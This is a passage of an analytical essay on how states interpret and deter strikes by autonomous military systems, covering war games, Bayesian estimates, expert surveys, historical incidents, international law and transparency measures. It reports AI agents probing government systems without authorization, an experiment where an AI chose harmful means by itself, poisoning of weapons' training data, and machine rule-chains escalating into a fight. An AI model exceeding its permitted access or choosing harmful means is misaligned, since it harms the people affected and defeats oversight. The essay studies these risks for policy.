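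China then blockaded Japan on the advice of its AI, which assigned one destroyer to one port, and the blockade failed. The move baffled the American players, who looked for a purpose behind it, as an analyst using Allison's Model I would, and could not find one.

China next began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent submarine-hunting aircraft, also uncrewed, China shot them down. China may have considered these attacks fairly safe because nobody had died. Japan and the United States thought otherwise and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China responded with a large missile attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

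RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. That fits the frigate example, because a state that puts its sailors in danger risks more to send the signal. If they died, the state would also face pressure to retaliate, which would make it harder to back down. But RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment.

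According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered escalation least likely when people decide and mostly machines are in danger, and most likely when machines decide and people are in danger. Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the first arrangement also left China to decide when the conflict would escalate.

RAND also reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts raise the level of conflict without anyone intending them to. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account gives more weight to the Americans' inability to understand the AI's choices and to how easy the players found it to attack machines. Sinking the submarine, at least, looks like a considered human decision.

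One game can't separate these causes. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to repeat the game with slower systems and otherwise identical forces. The outcome also depended on who was playing. Neither side had forces like these in 2020, so the participants had to imagine how the machines would behave. The blockade illustrates how an AI's choice might confuse an opponent, but it can't show how often a real system would make such a choice.

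### When the two sides mean different things by deterrence

A strike can also be deliberate without being the start of a war. Dmitry Adamsky, a scholar of Russian strategy, argues in *The Russian Way of Deterrence* (2023) that Russian experts use their word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, more broadly than Western theorists do. It covers military and non-military pressure, in peace and in war, and can include limited force to shape an opponent's behaviour. Most Western theorists would say deterrence had failed once the shooting started. A Russian commander might therefore intend a limited strike as a warning, and a Western government might read it as the opening of an attack.

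Automation adds a third possible explanation for a strike, and the two misunderstandings make each other worse. We keep the earlier 0.2 chance that State A is hostile and divide the remaining 0.8 between two kinds of peaceful state. We assume a 0.3 chance that State A doesn't want a war but has a doctrine of warning strikes, and that such a state would deliberately fire one in this crisis with probability 0.2. The other 0.5 is the chance that State A neither wants a war nor uses warning strikes. Either kind of peaceful state may also attack by error, with a true probability of 0.15. After a strike, State B's estimate of the chance that State A is hostile depends on what its analysts know.

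| | Analysts assume an error rate of 0.02 | Analysts know that the error rate is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| They don't know about warning strikes | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| They know about warning strikes | 0.62 | 0.41 |

An analyst who misses both explanations is more than twice as confident of hostility as the evidence justifies. Jervis expected this sort of error to be hardest to correct when observers lack the relevant concept, and easier when they have the concept but don't think it applies. For example, an analyst who has never heard of warning strikes won't look for signs of one.

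Even people in the same army can misunderstand each other when their assumptions differ. On 27 November 1941, Washington told General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short took it to mean sabotage. Japan bombed Pearl Harbor ten days later.

The argument from doctrine is limited because military writings show how officers are taught to think, not what a president will do in a crisis. Russian and Western leaders have also sometimes understood each other well enough. In 1962, for example, Khrushchev did not let the American plane that strayed over Siberia prevent a settlement, whatever the Soviets believed about accidents.

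Governments can also explain a strike before they carry it out. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. President Putin presented the launch as a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against targets in Russia. Moscow had notified Washington shortly beforehand, which made the Americans less likely to mistake the launch for an accident or the start of a nuclear attack. State A can't send such a notice before a strike that its own leaders don't expect.

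## How do governments respond when a machine acts without an order?

When researchers asked American experts about an attack that nobody had ordered, the experts were harsher if a machine was involved. One might expect State B to be lenient in such a case, because an attack is weaker evidence of hostility if machines sometimes fire in error, as the Bayes example showed, and leaders whose machine malfunctioned seem less guilty than leaders who gave an order.

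### Two experiments with national security experts

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments in which US national security experts read about a crisis between states. In each experiment, respondents read the same story except for a detail that the researchers varied at random, so any difference in their answers came from that detail or from chance.

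Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude from two experiments that national security professionals are less forgiving of AI systems than of people who make similar mistakes. In one, experts were less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed their own side's intelligence. In the other, a rival's weapon killed American troops by accident, and experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation if the weapon was AI-enabled than if only human operators were involved.

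Caution about AI analysis could weaken a defender's threats. With the original values in the deterrence inequality, a challenger holds back if it expects the chance of a response to be above 20 percent. Suppose State B would have a 25 percent chance of responding to an attack if people had analysed the evidence, but only a 15 percent chance if software had. A challenger that knew this would attack only if State B relied on software.

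The two results could also work against each other in the same crisis. If State A's automated missiles sink a ship and an automated system reports it to State B, State B's officials may be more inclined to retaliate because the attack was automated, but less inclined because the report was automated too. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

### What are the experts punishing?

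Respondents in the accident experiment read that the deaths were accidental. Unless many of them disbelieved this, a belief that the rival wanted a war does not explain why they were harsher toward the AI-enabled weapon.

Those who retaliated may have been punishing the decision to delegate. Although nobody ordered the accident, somebody bought the weapon, judged that it was ready and sent it where it could kill people. On this reading, retaliation is a response to a human choice, and a threat can influence that choice.

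Suppose replacing a crew with a machine saves State A 2 units and carries a 5 percent risk of a fatal accident. If State A expects retaliation for an accident to do 30 units of damage, the expected loss is 1.5 units and automation is worthwhile. If it expects 50 units of damage because a machine was responsible, the expected loss is 2.5 units and it should keep the crew. Harsher retaliation for accidents caused by machines could therefore discourage careless automation, provided State A knows about it before buying the weapon.

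But the experts might have had other reasons. A navy can court-martial a careless gunner, which the victim may accept as justice, but nobody can court-martial software. The experts may also have expected the accident to happen again, since every ship in a fleet may run the same program. Or they might have held machines to a higher standard.

Research outside the military gives the delegation reading only mixed support. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a person gave an AI system a harmless goal, and the system chose harmful means by itself and lost money. Participants blamed the system more than the person who had delegated the task. They also thought the system had done more to cause the loss and was better able to foresee it. Of their explanations, 26 percent mentioned intent or foreseeability and 20 percent mentioned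 the system's autonomy.

If national security experts think the same way, they may be angrier with the weapon than with the leaders who deployed it, but they would still have to direct any retaliation at the leaders' country. The comparison is loose because a navy that arms a machine has a less innocent purpose than the person in that experiment, and the experiment involved a financial loss rather than a death.

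*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes earlier studies in which people blamed AI systems less than humans but more than simple machines such as vending machines. It also cites evidence that people overreact to crashes caused by autonomous vehicles. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, some people vandalised other autonomous vehicles. The experts' harshness might be a similar reaction to an unfamiliar kind of harm. If so, it could fade as such weapons become common.

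A new experiment could separate these explanations by varying what the rival's leaders knew and did. If experts punish careless delegation, they should be more lenient when the rival has tested its weapon thoroughly and harsher when its leaders have ignored a warning. If they fear another incident, they should be more lenient once the rival withdraws the weapon.

Nobody seems to have repeated the accident experiment, and Lin-Greenberg's CV (2025) lists no apparent follow-up. The closest later work is by Christopher Whyte, who ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. Participants had no AI, AI that supported their decisions, or AI with the authority to decide for itself. According to Virginia Commonwealth University, where Whyte works, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people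 do in a traditional crisis when AI was only a tactical aid.

Whyte's results fit the general idea that professionals are wary of AI, but they don't fully agree with those of Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, whose experts became more cautious even when AI only analysed intelligence. Whyte did not test how people respond to a rival's mistake, so the results can't confirm the finding about retaliation.

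It is also unclear whether experts in other countries would react as Americans did. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for autonomous weapons in similar ways in all four countries. This is weak evidence that attitudes to machine errors don't vary greatly between countries, because the respondents were members of the public and were asked about using such weapons, not about how to respond to a rival's accident.

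If the accident result holds up, an attacker that calls its strike a malfunction may avoid suspicion of hostile intent but face more retaliation than if it had blamed a careless officer. A government whose software really failed would then have a reason to falsely blame a person.

### An airliner in 1988 and a missile in 2022

Governments have had to respond to fatal or dangerous errors in real life, though the two best-documented cases here involved no modern AI.

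The first case is Iran Air flight 655, which USS Vincennes shot down on 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq war, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the Airbus took off for Dubai, and the crew mistook it for a fighter. US Navy investigators later found that the ship's combat system had shown the plane climbing, while crew members told the captain it was descending toward them.

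The US government described the shooting as a mistake made in self-defence. President Ronald Reagan expressed regret but called the shooting a proper defensive action. The Pentagon first said that the airliner had been descending and had been outside its normal air corridor. Both claims were false, and the Navy did not correct them until August. Vice President George H. W. Bush told the UN Security Council that Iran shared the blame because it had let an airliner fly over a battle.

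Iran's government called the shooting a deliberate crime. Its leaders may have privately held a milder view, but they had reasons to suspect it was intentional. The United States was leaning toward Iraq in the war, American ships had sunk Iranian vessels in April, and the errors in the first American account all favoured the Navy.

Iran complained to the Security Council rather than openly attacking in response, and about two weeks after the shooting it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the shooting helped persuade Iranian leaders that Washington would not let them win the war, although Iran was also losing battles and running out of money. If they are right, the accident influenced Iran as a deliberate threat would have. Investigators at first suspected that Iran had arranged the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 that December in revenge, but a court eventually convicted a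 Libyan intelligence officer. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and Washington paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal responsibility.

The second case began on 9 March 2022, when an Indian missile flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force had tracked it since it was over India. The next day Pakistan's military spokesman publicly described the flight, but he didn't call it an attack and said it was for India to explain.

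India took two days to acknowledge the launch. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident deeply regrettable and promised an inquiry. In August, the Indian air force blamed human error instead and dismissed three officers for not following standard procedures.

Pakistan never fully accepted either version. Its foreign ministry summoned India's senior diplomat, asked why India had not warned Pakistan immediately and demanded a joint investigation. It also asked whether the armed forces or some rogue element had controlled the missile. That question bears directly on the unitary actor assumption, because a missile fired by a rogue officer would not be evidence of the Indian government's aims. Pakistan did not retaliate, and Prime Minister Imran Khan said it could have responded but had shown restraint.

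Neither Iran nor Pakistan believed everything it was told, but neither responded with open force. A government can therefore hold back without being convinced that an attack was a mistake. Iran was exhausted and much weaker than the United States. Pakistan had suffered no deaths, and a war with India could have become nuclear. For both governments, the likely result of fighting mattered more than doubts about whether the attack was intended.

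These cases can't show whether people judge machines more harshly than humans, because the cases also differed in the number of deaths, the balance of power and whether a war was already going on. If the Indian missile had killed 290 people, Pakistan might have responded very differently to the same explanation.

An explanation also loses value if a government uses it often. The law professor Crootof (2026) recalls two American strikes. Washington called the first, which killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015, a "tragic incident", and the second, which killed ten civilians in August 2021, a "tragic mistake". She expected a similar label for the 2026 strike on the Iranian school, whose toll she puts at 175 or more. Each label may be accurate, but families and governments that keep hearing such labels have less reason to distinguish an unavoidable error from one that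 better checks would have prevented.

### AI agents that no government sent

In 2026, private companies' AI agents entered government systems without orders from any state. An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task and chooses the steps itself. One case involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In another, OpenAI's agents probed US government sites over the summer, which the company disclosed in September.

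An official who discovers such an intruder faces a version of State B's problem. The agent might come from a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or a company that has lost control of its product. In each case its behaviour may look purposeful, because the software is pursuing some goal, but that goal may not belong to anyone the official could deter or punish. OpenAI's disclosure helped to establish the agents' origin in the case of the American sites. Without it, officials would have had to infer that origin from what the agents did.

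These incidents only partly resemble a military accident. They killed nobody and did not occur during a confrontation between armed forces. A company can also apologise and stop a product without appearing to surrender, which is harder for a government in a crisis.

Machines that act without an order expose a gap in the usual ways of describing hostile acts. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication about law and security, discusses whether AI can commit foreign interference if no foreign power directs it. The traditional rule against intervention in another country's affairs assumes that harmful acts are purposeful and that a state is responsible for them. An AI agent that strays into a government portal may satisfy neither assumption, however serious the result.

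### How lawyers assign responsibility without proving intent

Lawyers can use international law to judge a state's use of force even if nobody can establish what its leaders wanted. They ask whether the act can be attributed to the state, whether the state made an excusable mistake, and whether it took enough care.

Deciding that an act belongs to a state is called attribution. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in 2001. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. The Soviet Union would therefore have been responsible for shooting down the U-2 over Cuba, even though Moscow had not ordered it. The same reasoning should cover a weapon that a navy deploys. But a private company's conduct normally counts as a state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its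 own. The United States therefore isn't responsible for an AI agent merely because an American company built it.

Legal attribution and Allison's Model I both treat the state as a unit, but attribution does so to decide who is responsible for an act, while Model I does so to explain why the act happened. A lawyer can therefore attribute a strike to State A without claiming that State A wanted it. State B would be wrong to treat that legal conclusion as evidence of hostility.

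The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state that fires at an innocent ship breaks the law however careful it was, because there was no attack. After shooting down an Iran Air airliner, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible if it honestly but mistakenly believed an attack was under way. Britain, Italy, France, Argentina, Japan, Germany and Brazil seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively proposed excusing such a mistake if it was honest and objectively reasonable and the state had no time to deliberate. Under this approach, judges would consider only what the state knew when it fired.

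The standard of care is the amount of effort the law requires. A careful state can make a mistake without breaking the law under a reasonableness standard, which seems to have more support than strict liability, under which effort is no excuse. This part of the law is unsettled because there are few precedents for force used in mistaken self-defence and almost none for autonomous weapons.

When a person fires, a court can ask what a sensible officer would have done with the same information. If a machine fires by itself, the court would have to examine earlier human choices, including whether the developers had enough good training data, whether they tested the weapon in realistic conditions and whether commanders sent it somewhere it could operate properly. State A could also have hired people to try to hack its weapon and tested it against other countries' likely systems. Lawyers disagree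 about whether a reasonable state must do all this or whether it would be exceptional caution.

### A flawed machine and a poisoned one

Suppose State A builds armed underwater vehicles that stay at sea indefinitely and fire missiles at the source of any attack they detect. Two of State B's warships cross State A's coastal waters peacefully, as international law allows. The vehicles misclassify the passage as an imminent attack and sink both ships.

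Under strict liability, State A has broken the law. If the law requires only that State A acted reasonably, its liability depends on how well it built and tested the vehicles. State A should have to prove that it did this well, since it holds the records. It might owe compensation even if its mistake was reasonable, though lawyers dispute this. If the law also required State A to try hacking its own vehicles and to have very high confidence in their performance, it would probably lose, because such checks should have revealed the flaw. A reasonable government would also switch off the remaining vehicles and test them again.

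State B can make this judgment without knowing whether State A's leaders are friendly. But it needs evidence from State A's laboratories, and State A's own engineers may be unable to explain the error. Under the legal method, State B has to find out State A's secret test results instead of its secret intentions. This is easier if State A opens its files, but not much easier if it refuses.

In a different case, State B secretly corrupts ("poisons") the data that State A uses to train its vehicles. The vehicles mistake a State C cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers for a warship about to attack. They fire at the cruise ship and at a naval operations centre in State C.

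State C would blame State A, whose missiles hit it. If State B poisoned the data before State A's tests, State A is probably responsible, because reasonable security and testing should have caught the problem. If State B hacked the vehicles after the tests, State A could plead *force majeure*, meaning that an event beyond its control made it impossible to meet its obligations. The plea fails if State A's own conduct contributed to the event or State A had accepted the risk. Some lawyers would say that anyone who sends armed autonomous vehicles to sea has accepted the risk of hacking.

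State B's responsibility depends partly on what it could foresee. Corrupting data is not normally a use of force in itself, but the case that State B caused an illegal attack on State C is stronger if it could foresee that the vehicles would fire at other countries. State B could still be responsible even if it did not want anyone to die.

State C has to act before any court decides this. Force in self-defence is lawful only if it is necessary, and State C should not consider it necessary if it believes that hackers caused the strike and that State A has regained control. So State A has a strong reason to contact State C immediately and share what its technicians have found. State B might benefit if the other two fought, and has no reason to confess.

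### A fight between two machines

In the last case, every machine follows its rules and none is hacked. State A and State B have separately built and tested armed underwater vehicles. State A's vehicles detect State B's just outside State A's coastal waters.

| What the vehicles do | The rule they follow |
|---|---|
| State A's move closer and use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound | Collect information about foreign vehicles |
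| State B's jam the sonar with noise | Jam any adversary's active sonar |
| State A's fire warning shots near the source of the noise | Treat jamming as hostile and fire a warning |
| State B's fire missiles and sink State A's vehicles | Defend against anything that shoots toward them |

None of these rules is an order to start a fight, and an officer who read any one of them alone might find it sensible. The battle occurs because each action triggers the next, and it would stop if either side changed a single rule. For example, State A's vehicles could ignore jamming, or State B's could move away from a warning shot.

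Neither state expected its vehicles to meet another uncrewed system, so neither discovered this danger beforehand. Testing alone would not easily have revealed it. If each side's vehicles have ten rules for responding to others, there are 100 possible pairs of one State A rule and one State B rule. State A knows its own ten rules but can only guess at State B's.

The warning shot fails because, as Jervis would recognise, a signal's meaning depends on a shared understanding. Sailors know that a shot placed to miss is an order to stop, but State B's engineers never designed their vehicles to treat it that way. The vehicles detected a shot in their direction and responded as they would to an attack.

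A threat during the encounter could not have prevented the fight, because State A's vehicles did not take punishment into account and no leader was choosing between war and peace. Afterward, State A's government would learn that State B had destroyed its vehicles, and State B's would learn that State A had fired first. Each government could easily conclude that the other had planned the fight.

Lawyers could criticise both governments. The US Navy's 2022 legal handbook says that warning shots are not a use of force, so State A's rule is not illegal in itself. But jamming is not very threatening, and State A could have required milder warnings first. State B's vehicles were in international waters, so its lawyers could argue that shots near them were a hostile act. It is less clear that a state may use missiles to protect an uncrewed machine.

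Both governments might plead *force majeure*, arguing that they could not have expected the encounter. This argument might have been convincing in 2015, when such vehicles were rare. Many states now use them, so each should have foreseen that its vehicles would meet another state's. Each government could have tested its vehicles against machines with unfamiliar rules and made them slower to treat another machine's behaviour as a threat.

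## What could make the decision-maker and its intent visible to an adversary?

The battle between the underwater vehicles might not have started if State B had told State A that its vehicles answer any shot toward them with missiles, because State A could then have decided not to fire warning shots. Governments have begun to make promises and exchange information about military AI. State B could use such information both before a crisis, when it needs to know who decides so that it can threaten someone who can still change the outcome, and after a strike, when it needs to know what State A intended.

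| Measure | What it tells State B about who decides | What it tells State B about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | Only that a person gives the final order | Very little |
| Incidents agreement | Very little | Something, because a breach of an agreed rule stands out |
| Crisis channel | Very little | A good deal, if State B believes the message |
| Declaration of delegated authority | A good deal | Something, because errors are likelier where machines may fire |
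| Records of each encounter | A good deal, after the event | A good deal, after the event |
| Promise to pay for wrongful strikes | Very little | Something, if a hostile state would refuse to promise |

### Pledges about nuclear weapons

In a July 2022 working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites their agreement as a sign that even rivals share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war.

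The Biden–Xi statement covers only the final decision, so a president who relies entirely on an AI warning has still kept the promise. The 2022 paper goes further because "informing" a decision could include warning and advice. But the three governments did not specify which actions are critical or how much human involvement is enough. An officer who forwards every alert from the software is involved, even though she adds nothing to it. Horowitz suggests that states could also agree on human involvement in early-warning systems, which would close part of this gap.

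Both pledges give an adversary a reason to keep addressing its threats to political leaders. They also make intent slightly clearer, because a leader who has promised that no machine can launch can't easily blame a machine afterward.

Horowitz's examples do not include Russia, but its president, Vladimir Putin, signed a joint declaration with Xi and Donald Trump on 19 November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three reaffirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) does not list AI among the points of agreement.

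Pledges to keep a person in control of missile launches are hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell from a silo whether a launch would depend on a person. Engineers can change the software the day after an inspection, and even the full code wouldn't show whether the officer at the console ever refuses. A government that had secretly automated its launch system could make the same promise almost as easily, so the promise alone should barely change a rival's estimate of whether a person is in control.

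A nuclear state could make its promise not to rely on automatic launch more believable by storing its warheads apart from its missiles, so that crews would need hours to join them. Inspectors could check this, and no software could launch the weapons until then. A state that secretly relied on automatic launch would lose the speed it wanted. But an honest state would also lose the ability to retaliate quickly, and one that feared for its second-strike forces would probably refuse.

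### A broader promise, in fewer words

On 20 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed the day before to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to not launching a "major military operation" without a human. The first wording would cover State A's interceptors, but the second might not, since a missile fired at one ship may not count as a major operation.

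Neither government put the agreement into a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account is vaguer than Bessent's. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted both countries to always keep AI under human control, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the whole operation.

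If State A's defence minister approves a patrol on Monday and the interceptors fire by themselves on Thursday, a human was involved, but State B still doesn't know who decides on Thursday. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders might come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. A vague pledge of human involvement could then mislead State B into threatening a commander who no longer has much influence over the decision.

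### Rules for encounters

Rules about behaviour are easier to check than rules about software. In 1972, after years of collisions and mock attacks at sea, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required their ships to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and stop simulating attacks, but it did not require either navy to reveal how it made decisions. The two navies met regularly to go over incidents.

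Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model, with a forum where states would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. State A and State B could agree there that a shot aimed to miss means "stop", and then program their vehicles accordingly. They would need to discuss only the few rules that govern a first encounter. Each could check the other's compliance by watching its vehicles at sea.

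An agreement would also make any attack that still occurred stronger evidence of hostility. Suppose it cut the chance that a peaceful State A attacks by mistake from 0.15 to 0.05. With the values used earlier, State B's estimate of hostility after an attack would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. But a state planning a single surprise attack would give up little by obeying every rule for years beforehand.

The United States and China have a similar arrangement for crewed ships and aircraft, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. At a November 2026 meeting in Shanghai, officers from both countries reviewed how they had applied their rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Governments can suspend such talks when they most need them, as Beijing did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then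 speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. A separate US–China memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished in November 2026, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

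### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In late September 2026, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "SI", for "super intelligence". Just before the announcement, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argued that the two governments needed to be in the habit of talking before an emergency.

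US-China talks on AI have moved slowly. Bessent said in November that the next round would cover testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American side in the first round, in September, so economic officials rather than generals have been in charge.

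Officials can warn the other side only about incidents they know of. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that AI companies in the US and China do not currently provide the information that a safety channel between the two countries would need. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents to the government. China's government has broad power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies.

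If it works, the channel might suit incidents involving AI agents that no government sent. An American official could tell Beijing that an agent probing a Chinese ministry had escaped from a company's test, and name the company. It is less clear that either side would use it after a military accident. When the stray Indian missile landed in Pakistan, a prompt message would at least have addressed one of Pakistan's complaints.

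A hostile state can also report a malfunction within minutes, so speed alone doesn't make a message believable. State A could add information that a deceiver would not want to give away, such as the missile's flight path. Suppose a successful strike is worth 10 units to a hostile State A, and the flight path helps State B's defences cut the missile's chance of success from 90 to 30 percent. Sending the flight path then lowers a hostile State A's expected gain from 9 units to 3. If State A fired by mistake, it loses nothing by sending it, since it wants the missile to miss. This signal works only if the missile takes long enough to arrive and State A quickly notices that nobody ordered the launch.

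### Declaring who may fire

State A could announce in peacetime which of its weapons need a leader's order. It might say that only the president can launch its long-range missiles, while its coastal interceptors fire unless an officer stops them. State B would then know that a threat about the interceptors should reach State A's planners early.

The declaration would also help State B interpret a strike. Suppose a peaceful State A would fire by mistake with probability 0.15 where machines may act, as with interceptors, and 0.005 where the president must give the order, as with long-range weapons. State B would then put the probability that State A is hostile at 0.5 after an interceptor strike and 0.97 after a long-range one.

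State B should find the declaration's claim that the president controls the long-range missiles more convincing than its claim that the interceptors can fire by themselves. By making the first claim, State A gives up the excuse of a malfunction, which a government planning a disguised attack would want to keep. The claim would also hurt a government that had secretly automated those missiles, because State B would treat every error as the president's order. A deceiver loses nothing by making the second claim, and even gains an excuse to use later. The second claim becomes more believable if State A also accepts a burdensome obligation when the interceptors go wrong.

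### Records that can show an act was unordered

For each encounter, State A could record the sensor data, the software version, the threshold, the options on the officer's screen and what she pressed. It would also need a history of who changed the settings, because the log of a strike could accurately show that nobody ordered it even if a leader who wanted the strike had lowered the threshold the day before to let the machine fire.

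State A could also edit the log after a strike. To rule this out, it could deposit a "fingerprint" of each day's log with a neutral government. The fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from the log. It doesn't reveal what is in the log, but an altered log would produce a different fingerprint. After a disputed strike, State A would hand over the log, and State B could recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the deposited one.

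A match proves that nobody changed the log later, but the log could have been false from the start. To cheat, State A would have to write a false log almost as events happened and make it agree with whatever State B's own radars had recorded. The harder that is, the more State B can learn from the log. Suppose that after a strike State B puts the probability of hostility at 0.5, and that if State A's machine did err, State A can produce convincing records 80 percent of the time.

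| Chance that a hostile State A can fake convincing records | Estimate of hostility if State A produces them | Estimate of hostility if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When logs are hard to fake, honest states have a strong reason to keep backups. If a peaceful State A's only log burned with its missile battery, State A would look much more hostile to State B than if State B had never expected a log.

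### Accepting responsibility in advance

Under a legal standard of reasonable care, State A might owe nothing for an error it had tried hard to prevent. It could give up that defence and promise to pay for any ship its systems wrongly hit, whatever the cause, including hacking.

Suppose the payment is 10 units for each wrongful strike, and State A gains trust worth 2 units per crisis by promising. A peaceful state with an error rate of 0.02 expects to pay 0.2 units per crisis, and one with an error rate of 0.15 expects to pay 1.5, so both should promise. A hostile state that attacks in 60 percent of crises expects to pay 6 and should refuse. If the payment were 20 units, the less reliable peaceful state would expect to pay 3 and would refuse too. State B could then learn something about how reliable State A's systems are, as well as about its intentions.

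The promise stops working if a deceiver values the strike more than the money, or doesn't expect to pay. The United States took eight years to compensate the families of the Iranian airliner's victims, and the sum was small for a superpower. State A would be more convincing if it named a painful amount and put the money in an account it doesn't control.

### Objections to disclosure

Military officers may object that all this helps the enemy, for instance by showing State B's ships how close they can safely come. Horowitz warns that adversaries might hack or deceive early-warning algorithms, and details of the software would make that easier. State A can avoid much of this danger by disclosing who has authority but not the thresholds or the code, and by showing its logs only after a disputed strike. Some risk remains, because if State B knows that a battery can't fire without an officer's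 consent, it can infer that jamming her radio might keep the battery from firing.

Secrecy is risky because State B will still try to find out who or what makes State A's decisions and what it intends. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, observe that cyber espionage may help a state understand its opponent's intentions. But State A might discover spies in its command network and conclude that they were preparing to disable the network. A voluntary declaration by State A would give State B some of this information without that risk.

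Some governments may prefer ambiguity. A weak nuclear state might want its rivals to fear that a machine or a junior officer could launch, because that fear deters them. Such a state could be clear about who can give the order and still be vague about what would provoke it to fight. A state that hides both will struggle to prove its innocence after a real accident, and there were hints in the CSIS crisis games that secrecy may provoke harder strikes. These arguments won't persuade a government that thinks fear is its best protection, and other states can't force it to disclose its records.

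Forgiving malfunctions may still weaken deterrence. With the original values in the deterrence inequality, a state that expects a 30 percent chance of retaliation values an attack at −5 and holds back. If it expects State B to accept a false report of malfunction in half of the cases where State B would otherwise retaliate, the chance of retaliation falls to 15 percent and the value of the attack rises to +2.5.

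Compensation can close this gap. If the attacker must pay 4 units whenever State B doesn't retaliate, the value of the attack falls to −0.9. But if the attacker thinks it can avoid paying half the time, the value rises to +0.8, and falsely reporting a malfunction becomes worthwhile again.
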